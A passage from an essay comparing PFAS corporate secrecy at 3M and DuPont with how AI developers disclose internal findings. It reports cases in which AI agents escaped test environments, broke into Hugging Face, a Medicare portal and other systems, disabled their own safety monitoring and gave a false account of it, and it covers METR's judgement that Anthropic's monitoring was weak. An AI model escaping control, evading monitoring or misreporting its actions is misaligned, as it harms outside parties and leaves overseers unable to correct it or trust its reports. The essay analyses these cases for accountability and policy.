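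Counting deaths also misses most of what the Science Panel found. Testicular cancer is rarely fatal, high cholesterol is seldom recorded as a cause of death, and a mostly male workforce has few pregnancies. *PFAS Toxicity*, a 2026 review, lists deliberate manipulation of study designs among the reasons for mixed results. The DuPont paper shows little sign of that, since it reported the less favourable comparison alongside the more favourable one.

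### What a counterpart for chatbots would need

Among AI products, chatbots seem the most feasible to study this way. Hundreds of millions of people use them, to very different degrees, and some families have sued, blaming them for suicides and psychotic episodes. Like the residents, these families have trouble proving the cause, because people also become suicidal or psychotic without talking to a chatbot.

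A study would first need a defined outcome. The closest thing to a population count is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025. It estimates that in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so these shares are roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

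These numbers are evidence that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused their crises. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its estimates might change as its methods improved. It said an update had cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. The company defined the signs, searched its own logs and graded its own model, with help from clinicians it had recruited. It did not report whether heavier users were worse off.

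Medical records would provide a firmer measure of harm. Researchers in Denmark, led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, mostly by worsening delusions. Clinicians had recorded the illnesses independently of any AI company, but they noted chatbot use only when it came up, so the 38 cases cannot be used to calculate a rate of harm.

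Exposure data is harder to get. DuPont's emission records helped the Science Panel, but blood tests let it check exposure without relying on the company. The equivalent for a chatbot is the conversation log, which the developer holds. It would show how long someone talked, with which version of the model, and what the model answered. Users can download their own ChatGPT history, so a study could pay volunteers to donate it, much as Brookmar paid for blood. Deleted conversations would be missing, whereas PFOA stays in the blood for years.

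The comparison group is the most serious difficulty. Unlike the residents who drank C8 in their water, chatbot users choose how much they are exposed, and lonely or depressed people may choose to talk more. Roy Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed about 20,800 people and found that daily users had roughly 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. AI use could worsen depression, depressed people could use AI more, or both.

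Random assignment avoids this problem. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI gave 981 people one of several forms of ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, not the amount of use, and included no group without a chatbot, so this result has the same weakness as the survey. Developers are better placed to do such research. When a company tests two versions of a model on random groups of users, it already has a fair comparison and could track both groups' wellbeing with their consent.

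Independent investigators would need access to that data. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a right to request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks, including harm to mental wellbeing. The rules for making requests took effect in October 2025. The right covers only services that the European Commission has designated, and the threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function. Even if a designation covers search, it may not cover the private conversations that matter most here.

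Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to such conversations, but the C8 study shows one way to protect it. Brookmar held the identifiable records and gave the panel anonymised data, and a judge sealed the full data set. Residents who wanted to take part in follow-up studies gave separate consent.

Finally, the parties would have to agree beforehand on what result would count. DuPont accepted a "more likely than not" standard in exchange for seven years without injury suits and permanent protection against claims over unlinked diseases. An AI developer facing thousands of claims might want similar certainty, but one facing a few dozen has much less reason to pay for research that could create more plaintiffs.

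### Harms the method cannot reach

Even a very good study would have trouble detecting effects on the rarest outcomes. About 14 per 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a group the size of the panel's cancer cohort would have four or five suicides a year, or about one per exposure group. Researchers would need millions of participants or a more common outcome, such as hospital admissions.

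Another limit is how long such studies take. The panel needed seven years, long enough for a chatbot's developer to replace the model several times. A finding about an old version could still support a claim for damages or show that a design choice, such as a model's tendency to agree with its users, is dangerous.

For some of the gravest AI risks, researchers would have no cases to count until it was too late. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon, or a large group of AI agents escaped their developer's control, there might be only one event, with no comparison group and no range of doses. If a company uses a model only internally, there is no exposed public to survey. The early evidence for these risks consists of test results, near misses and staff observations, and most of it is inside the company.

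## What has come out so far about AI developers' internal findings

Some of this inside evidence reached the public in 2026. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and some concerns Anthropic, which makes Claude. The cases are recent and several are in court, so it matters whether a company has admitted a point, a judge or outside reviewer has found it to be true, or an opponent alleges it.

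### More than 80 incidents, 27 of them public

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction.) On 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

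State attorneys general then wanted to know what else had happened. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined several others in calling on OpenAI to be more open (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama's issued a subpoena (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California's, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

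In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that, by the state's count, OpenAI had made only 27 of these incidents public.

The public knows the figure of 80 only from the state, so it is the state's allegation about what OpenAI admitted. It is probably accurate, because Bonta would gain little by misreporting what OpenAI told his staff when OpenAI could easily correct him. OpenAI's public reply, at least as the press quoted it, did not dispute the number.

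On these figures, more than 50 incidents were still unpublished in mid-November. How worrying that is depends on the incidents, since "lost control" might cover anything from an agent opening a website it wasn't supposed to open to another incident like the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI may have published the serious cases and left out the trivial ones, which would be a sensible policy. Outsiders can't check this without details of the remaining incidents, which Bonta says OpenAI refused to give him.

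He alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" his investigation. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of having "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena. Only 47 days passed between that subpoena and the lawsuit, and companies often spend longer negotiating what they must hand over. No judge has ruled on whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

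*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the response to the lawsuit that an OpenAI spokesperson gave CNBC. The spokesperson said that the company had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The spokesperson also said that the lawsuit seemed to single OpenAI out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had found, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

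The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI should have noticed. Bonta alleges that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had got out. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If that is true, OpenAI did not hide the attack while it was happening, but its monitoring failed to detect hundreds of its agents attacking another company. Bonta can use this defence to support his accusation that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests.

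He sued under California's unfair business practices and public nuisance laws. The unfair practices law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, a tiny sum for OpenAI. It could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person misleading statements reached.

### The Australian Medicare portal

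In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age (2026) in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

About three months passed between the breach and the warning, but it is not clear for how much of that time OpenAI knew about the breach. Bonta alleges that OpenAI and others identified further attacks after the one on Hugging Face, and his list includes foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, presumably a reference to Medicare. If so, OpenAI took at least several weeks to notice the breach and then held the finding for at most about two months.

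DuPont had the cord blood sheet in its files and did not send it to the EPA. By contrast, an AI developer whose agents act faster than its staff can review them may have evidence in its logs for weeks before anyone there reads it. A duty to report promptly what employees know would not shorten the delay before they read the logs.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the town's secondary school, and then herself. Six of her eight victims were children. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account over gun violence in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

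OpenAI does not dispute this outline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. The Wall Street Journal made the earlier decision public, reporting that employees had discussed calling the police and decided against it, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report.

The dispute is over who made the decision and why. Seven families sued on 29 April, according to *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026). Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed another 30 complaints on 2 September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged Van Rootselaar "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian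 police. They say Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators, and that Altman approved the decision.

The plaintiffs allege Lehane's role "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but cannot yet prove it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim "absolutely false". He said that the investigators report to him, that Lehane had no part in the original decision, and that public relations was not a factor. In its statement to reporters, the company firmly denied Lehane's role but did not address whether the investigators had recommended a referral.

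British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the September lawsuits were filed because OpenAI had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province has since sued too.

### OpenAI's position on a duty to warn

Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reported on 18 September that the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss. OpenAI argues that no law required it to tell the police about Van Rootselaar's conversations. In particular, it says it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) summarises the motion. (California's Supreme Court established the therapist's duty in the 1970s, after a student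 killed a woman he had talked about killing in therapy.)

The argument has some force. A therapist knows the patient, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence in fiction or in anger. A broad duty to warn could lead it to report large numbers of harmless people. But the plaintiffs don't need such a broad duty, because OpenAI's system had already flagged this account and employees had discussed whether to call the police.

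OpenAI made a similar argument about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make in a case where OpenAI had banned the account over gun violence.

After the first lawsuits, the company said it notifies the police when users' conversations show an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but it denies that the law requires it to. The court has not yet decided the question.

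### The ruling on the chat logs

The complaints quoted Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI asked the court to keep those passages secret. On 3 December, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out her reasons.

OpenAI had based its request on British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of people's electronic messages. Corley found that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. Nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more that the request had been pending. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate"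 because the press had already reported many of the conversations.

Corley allowed narrow redactions, mainly of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons, and ordered the rest released on 8 December. The plaintiffs had also wanted to black out possible sexual content involving a minor. She refused because a central issue in the case was how ChatGPT responded to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems.

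Corley ruled about seven months after the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits were filed, while some papers sealed in the first Minnesota case against 3M may have stayed secret for up to 13 years. This comparison favors the newer case, because court filings are harder to seal than discovery documents. Her ruling also does not decide whether OpenAI was negligent.

A less redacted copy of one of OpenAI's motions became public on 7 December, a day before the date she had set. In it, OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs say updates in the autumn of 2025 made violent content easier for Van Rootselaar to get. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version, said she would switch to another AI tool, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90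 percent.

Mother Jones, relying on unnamed sources, had reported that ChatGPT told her how to get around its safeguards and gave her advice about 3D-printed gun parts. Both claims could be true, since a model that refuses 1,800 requests can still comply with others. The refusals support OpenAI's case that its safeguards often worked. But if many came from the second account, they also show that the model kept responding to warning signs while OpenAI did not know whose account it was.

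The logs show what Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT wrote to each other. The internal finding in this case is the review OpenAI's staff did in June 2025. The emails and notes that would show what the staff recommended, and to whom, would normally come out in discovery, but discovery may never reach them if Corley grants the motions to dismiss.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October 2026, without anyone having sued for the information. The review assesses part of a report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developer did not intend) was low.

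METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR based part of this judgement on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. The examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this outside reviewer's opinion against the examples. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since a detailed account of what its monitoring misses could help someone evade it. Similarly, DuPont's reports on the three rat studies let the public learn that there was cause for concern but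 not which chemicals were involved.

Still, the arrangement worked better than its nearest equivalent at 3M, a meeting whose final minutes allegedly left out a warning from the toxicologist Harold Hodge. METR saw confidential material and published its own conclusion, including the part unwelcome to Anthropic.

### What developers disclosed themselves

AI developers have also volunteered findings that 3M and DuPont would probably have kept to themselves. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic partly blamed the models' own behaviour, which it judged misaligned because they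 had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. By contrast, 3M's published article on its workers' blood found no ill effects.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most from May or June. On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then gave a false account of what it had done. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation. These two cases are the best evidence that some disclosure is voluntary, because the agents had acted on OpenAI's own systems and no outsider was likely to notice.

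Companies faced more pressure to make other disclosures. Hugging Face already knew about the July attack. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, but the owners of those systems could in principle have found out for themselves. OpenAI's public total rose from 19 in mid-October to 27, by the state's count, in mid-November, while Bonta was demanding information. The dates fit either explanation, that the company was simply working through its logs or that the investigation hurried it.

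Four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November 2026. In the *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, their lawyers at Platkin LLP allege that the companies were investigating first dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events. They list an attempt to hack a university library, a false report to the Philadelphia police and a case in which a model bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. These allegations come from news reports, and "thousands" could include many trivial events found by an automated search of logs.

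The nonprofits also quote the companies' general warnings, such as Anthropic's statement in its share-sale filing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Such warnings openly describe the scale of the danger but do not reveal any particular result.

### The AI lag table

The table uses the same columns as the one for PFAS, with "government" in place of the EPA and months in place of years. "Known inside" is the date the company had the finding, which can be well after the event.

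| Finding | Known inside | Government learned | Public learned | Channel | Lag in months (government / public) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, flagged and banned (OpenAI, admitted) | June 2025 | After the shooting on 10 February 2026 | After the shooting | Newspaper report, then lawsuits | about 8 or more / about 8 or more |
| 19 cases of misbehaving agents (OpenAI, admitted) | May or June 2026 at the earliest, for most | Not established | 16 October 2026 at the latest | OpenAI's own reports | unknown / up to 5½ for most |
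| Breach of the Medicare portal (OpenAI, confirmed by Australia's prime minister) | Between June and September 2026 | September 2026 | 23 September 2026 at the latest | Government told, then news reports | up to 4 / up to 4 |
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI, admitted) | July 2026, days after the attack | 24 August 2026 at the latest | 24 August 2026 at the latest | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which later published a report | under 2 / under 2 |
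| Four break-ins during tests (Anthropic, admitted) | Not established | Not established | 30 July to 9 September 2026 | Anthropic's own reports | cannot be calculated |
| Weaknesses in monitoring (Anthropic, reviewer's judgement) | July 2026 or earlier | Not established | 20 October 2026, without the examples | Outside reviewer | unknown / about 3 or more |
| Total of more than 80 losses of control (OpenAI, admitted according to California) | Not established | 16 November 2026 at the latest | 16 November 2026, as a number only | State investigation, then lawsuit | cannot be calculated |

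### Why the lags look so short

Every lag in the table that can be estimated is in months, whereas most of the PFAS lags were 13 years or more. Part of the difference is real, because an agent that breaks into another company's computers leaves traces there, and the victim may notice within days. PFOS in blood gave no such sign, and chemists needed specialised equipment to identify it. AI developers also face reporters, outside evaluators and state investigators who are already looking for problems, while few people outside the companies had heard of PFOA before 2000.

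But the table includes only findings that have come out, which biases it towards short lags. A finding from June 2025 that surfaced by December 2026 has a lag of at most 18 months, and one that will take ten years to surface is not in the table yet.

The PFAS record shows how misleading this can be. By the end of 1980, the companies held six of the nine findings in the PFAS table. Two of the six had certainly come out, the workers' blood results after four years and the monkey deaths after two at most. (The enlarged rat livers may also have counted, since journals reported them at some point in the 1980s.) Someone compiling the table at the end of 1980 would have concluded that the industry took about three years to disclose what it knew. The table would have left out three other findings that the companies already held, which took 18, 25 and 28 years to come out.

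California's figures suggest the same thing may be happening with AI. If 27 of more than 80 incidents on OpenAI's own list were public, then about two-thirds were still unpublished in mid-November, except as part of a total. However quickly the company had published the others, the lag for these could not yet be measured. Some may have been only weeks old, and OpenAI may publish them soon.

The findings that have surfaced probably also differ in kind from those that haven't. Most of the incidents in the table affected someone outside the company, such as a platform, a government or a town. The findings least likely to surface are those only the company could have seen, like DuPont's cord blood sheet or a worrying test on a model that an AI developer never released.

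Weak monitoring can also make a company look quicker to disclose than it was, because the table measures the lag from when the company learns of the problem. A developer that takes two months to notice a breach and one week to report it has a lag of one week. A developer that notices at once and takes a month to report looks worse in the table, although the victim hears sooner.

A lag of a few months can also be too long. OpenAI's staff reviewed Van Rootselaar's account about eight months before the shooting, but the public learned of the review only afterward, when the police could no longer use the information to prevent the attack. It is unknown whether a report to the police would have prevented it.

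## What employees could reveal

Employees are usually the first to know about an internal finding, as OpenAI's staff were with Van Rootselaar's account. They can pass it on without waiting for a lawsuit or a pattern of illness. At 3M, two scientists understood by 1999 that PFOS had spread far beyond the company's factories. One wrote to the EPA, and the other said nothing in public for more than twenty years.

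### Richard Purdy's letter

Purdy, who studied how chemicals affect wildlife, resigned from 3M on 28 March 1999 after about 18 years there. He emailed his resignation letter to five colleagues and two EPA officials, one of them Charles Auer, who was directing the agency's Chemical Control Division by 2000.

Purdy (1999), in *Rich Purdy's resignation*, called PFOS the most insidious pollutant since PCB, an industrial chemical the United States banned in the 1970s. Much of the letter lists what he had already tried. He spent seven months asking to hire consultants on ecological risk and never got permission even to interview any. He spent nine months asking for a sample of PFOS to test, then learned that the division had apparently had one all along. He waited ten months for permission to visit a customer that held toxicity data, and came back without seeing the data. He also felt guilty that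 3M was slow to tell customers how widely PFOS had spread, so he told the ones he knew.

Purdy's most useful disclosure concerned 3M's May 1998 report to the EPA that it had found PFOS in the blood of animals. He wrote that this was "true but omits the most significant information". Some of the animals were eaglets, too young to have eaten anything except fish that their parents had caught in remote lakes, so the chemical must have been moving through the food chain far from any factory. An EPA official reading 3M's report could not have known this and would have had no reason to ask about it.

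On 26 May 1999, 3M sent the EPA a supplement containing the missing information. Charles Reich, the executive who sent it, had overruled the committee of 3M scientists in March 1998. In the legal brief that Swanson attached to her testimony, Minnesota's lawyers argue that Purdy forced the company to act. The timing fits the state's argument, as does 3M's agreement a month later to audit itself, but the company was already under scrutiny, and Purdy's letter may only have made it act sooner.

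The EPA's explanation does not mention Purdy. Auer (2000), in *PFOS Presentation to CMA*, told a chemical industry group that the agency had acted because of widespread human exposure and a study in which the offspring of exposed rats died. Both pieces of evidence came from 3M. An official speaking to manufacturers had good reason not to mention an informant, so the omission is only weak evidence that Purdy's letter did not matter.

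3M's managers asked Purdy to stay after he resigned, and he was back within weeks. He left for good in February 2000, three months before 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS. According to FOX 9's *3M watchdog says he 'agonized' over PFAS chemicals in video deposition*, 3M scientists testified that his exit had surprised them and that he had expected more than they could deliver. Larry Zobel, 3M's medical director, explained in Minnesota Public Radio's *Toxic Traces* (2005) that the company would report everything, but only once it had final, validated data. Waiting for such data is sound practice for a journal article, but not for reporting under section 8(e).

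Purdy told the same programme that he was proud of much of 3M's science. He compared 3M to a driver who runs a stop sign, realises it and stops, and DuPont to a hit-and-run driver.

### Kris Hansen's silence

In 1997 Kris Hansen was a chemist in her second year at 3M when her boss, Jim Johnson, asked her to find out whether an outside laboratory had made a mistake. The laboratory had measured PFOS in the blood of 3M's workers, and it kept finding a contaminant in the Red Cross blood it used for comparison, which should have been clean.

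ProPublica's *How 3M executives convinced a scientist the forever chemicals she found* (2024) tells her story. She tested blood from hundreds of people in several states and found PFOS in every sample. Managers suggested that her equipment was contaminated, so she cleaned the machine and then the entire laboratory. Finally, she tested older blood and blood from other countries. A contaminated machine would have produced PFOS in every sample, but those collected before 3M made PFOS contained none, and neither did some from rural China. Swedish samples from 1957 and 1971 did contain it.

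In early 1999 she presented her work to the chief executive, Livio DeSimone. She remembers the executives asking who had told her to do the research and whom she had informed, and DeSimone appearing to fall asleep. Afterwards, she says, her new boss, Dale Bacon, restricted her to experiments that a supervisor requested and told her not to ask what the results meant. Bacon told ProPublica that he did not remember specifics. DeSimone had died by then, and 3M did not answer questions about the meeting.

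The EPA already had Hansen's main result by then, because 3M had reported it in May 1998 without telling her. She could still have revealed how long the company had known. In 1998 Richard Newmark told her that 3M had made the match to PFOS in the 1970s and that lawyers had advised against revealing it. Bacon asked her to type up her notes and, she recalls, told her not to email them. Those notes, which ProPublica reproduces, are the 3M document containing Newmark's recollection about the lawyers. In May 2000 a 3M executive told the press that the blood-bank finding was a "complete surprise", which Hansen knew was untrue.

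Hansen moved to another part of 3M and avoided the subject for 19 years. She contacted a reporter about five years after Minnesota published the company's documents in 2018, and by then 3M had eliminated her job. She told ProPublica that the medical director had said there were no effects, and that her expertise was in detecting chemicals, not judging their harm. Her income also helped support a family of five. When the reporter suggested that she might not have wanted to know, she agreed.

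Johnson says he found PFOS in blood from the general public in the late 1970s and later tried to persuade several executives to stop making it. By his account, he eventually hired the outside laboratory, knowing that it would also test the general public's blood, gave Hansen the follow-up work and took early retirement. If this is true, he brought his finding to light by arranging for someone else to repeat it. He was 81 when he told the story, and it makes him look good, but a 1991 report he wrote for Bacon on measuring PFOS in body fluids confirms that he knew the subject before Hansen arrived.

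### Why so little came out

Nobody at Hansen's level had all the information. She knew that PFOS was in everyone's blood, but not that it had killed rats and monkeys in 3M's studies twenty years earlier. Purdy knew about eaglets and fish meal. People higher up had more of the information. Bacon, who supervised Hansen, had received Johnson's 1991 report and was one of the five colleagues to whom Purdy sent his letter. Large companies divide work this way for ordinary reasons, so it doesn't prove that 3M planned to hide anything. But it meant that each scientist could doubt whether what they knew was worth risking their career over.

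Reassurances also led employees to wait. Purdy put off warning customers because managers kept assuring him that 3M would do it. Hansen believed the medical director, who was better qualified than she was to judge harm.

People who persisted suffered for it. At a picnic in 1999, one of Scotchgard's inventors asked Hansen whether ruining other people's careers made her feel powerful. Johnson described himself as a loyal soldier and said he had not wanted to be fired. Since Congress passed it in 1976, TSCA has barred retaliation against employees who help the EPA enforce it, but it gives them only 30 days to complain to the Department of Labor. A scientist would have had to recognise the punishment and find a lawyer within a month, and it is hard to say when a punishment such as being left out of meetings began.

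Purdy wrote to people who could judge his evidence, though Auer said in June 2000 that his staff had not yet fully reviewed the data 3M had sent. Others had no suitable person to tell. Donald Taves and William Guy, the university scientists who could have used 3M's result, left the field, one for psychiatry and the other for dentistry. Fardin Oliaei, a scientist at Minnesota's pollution agency, found PFAS in half the fish she examined from a national park. According to PEER, a group that supports public employees, the agency repeatedly refused to let her widen the investigation, and she filed a federal whistleblower complaint in May 2005. Minnesota Public Radio reported that the state was by then planning similar research, which 3M would carry out and pay for.

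### The promises OpenAI's leavers made

AI researchers have a financial reason to stay silent that Hansen did not, because much of their pay is in company shares. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting researcher, refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

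Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from the promise.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to let employees raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against those who go public after other routes fail. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns later that year.

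Under these changes, a former employee may say that OpenAI is reckless but must still keep a particular test result confidential. Much of what employees have said since has been general criticism of this kind. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was "in peril", but he described no specific finding. The California Attorney General quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such warnings carry some weight because of who gives them, but unlike Purdy's letter, they don't identify a document that a regulator could request.

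The more specific disclosures have come through the press. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages. The Wall Street Journal's report on the Tumbler Ridge account, which came after the shooting, presumably also relied on insiders.

### What the law now protects

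*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear whistleblower protections because they could reveal more than developers choose to publish. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had requested the report, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law took effect in January 2026, and it places safety duties on frontier developers and gives some of their employees whistleblower protections.

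SB 53 protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It lets them disclose information if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident or course of conduct. The harm must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

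Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court to stop it and can recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

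The European Union's protection is broader. The AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most capable models, opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco can use the channel but would struggle to enforce European protection against a Californian employer.

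In May 2025, senators from both parties, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would apply nationwide. The bill went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

| | SB 53 | EU whistleblower rules | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, among others | Current and former employees and contractors |
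| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act | Breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions | Breaches of federal law, security lapses and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with power to investigate | The employer or the authorities, and the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
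| Help after retaliation | Court order and legal fees | Varies by country, but the employer must justify its action | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

### Purdy's letter under SB 53

Suppose Purdy had worked for a frontier developer in 2026 and sent the same kind of letter about a model. He would probably count as a covered employee under SB 53, because his job was to assess risk. The consultants he wanted to hire would have seen the same data, but the law covers only employees. Earlier California proposals had included contractors.

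It is doubtful whether Hansen would be protected. She measured chemicals and left others to judge the risk, as an engineer who maintains a developer's monitoring logs might. Her managers' instruction not to ask what results meant would have made her even less likely to meet the definition. A company could therefore weaken an employee's protection by limiting their duties.

SB 53 protects disclosures to a federal authority, so it would cover Purdy's emails to the EPA but not his conversations with customers.

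The main obstacle to protection would be the content of the disclosures. Purdy was worried about whales and seals, and SB 53 counts only harm to people and property. Even slow harm to people, spread across a population, would fit poorly under a definition written for disasters. The OpenAI investigators who reviewed Van Rootselaar's account would face the same problem. Eight people died at Tumbler Ridge, far fewer than 50, and a user planning a shooting is not on the list of things a model must do for a risk to qualify. An investigator who had called the Canadian police would probably have had no protection under SB 53, since its "federal authority" presumably means an American one.

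He might do better with his complaint about the eaglets. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee can report a filing about such a risk that is literally true but omits the important fact. California's general whistleblower law would also help, because it covers all employees who reasonably believe that their employer has broken a law, and the real Purdy believed that section 8(e) obliged 3M to report his assessment. An employee's protection therefore depends heavily on what the company must disclose.

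A researcher who only suspects a danger, and takes confidentiality seriously, is in a harder position. "Reasonable cause" does not require proof, but the researcher has to guess whether a judge would later agree that they had it. They need only a good-faith belief to use the anonymous internal channel, and using it breaks no confidence. The channel's monthly updates would have helped Purdy while he waited for the fishmeal analysis, but the channel cannot make a company run such a test. Anonymity also offers little protection in a small team, since colleagues at 3M would have known who had been calculating killer whales' exposure.

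### Rewards, wider coverage and the employers' case

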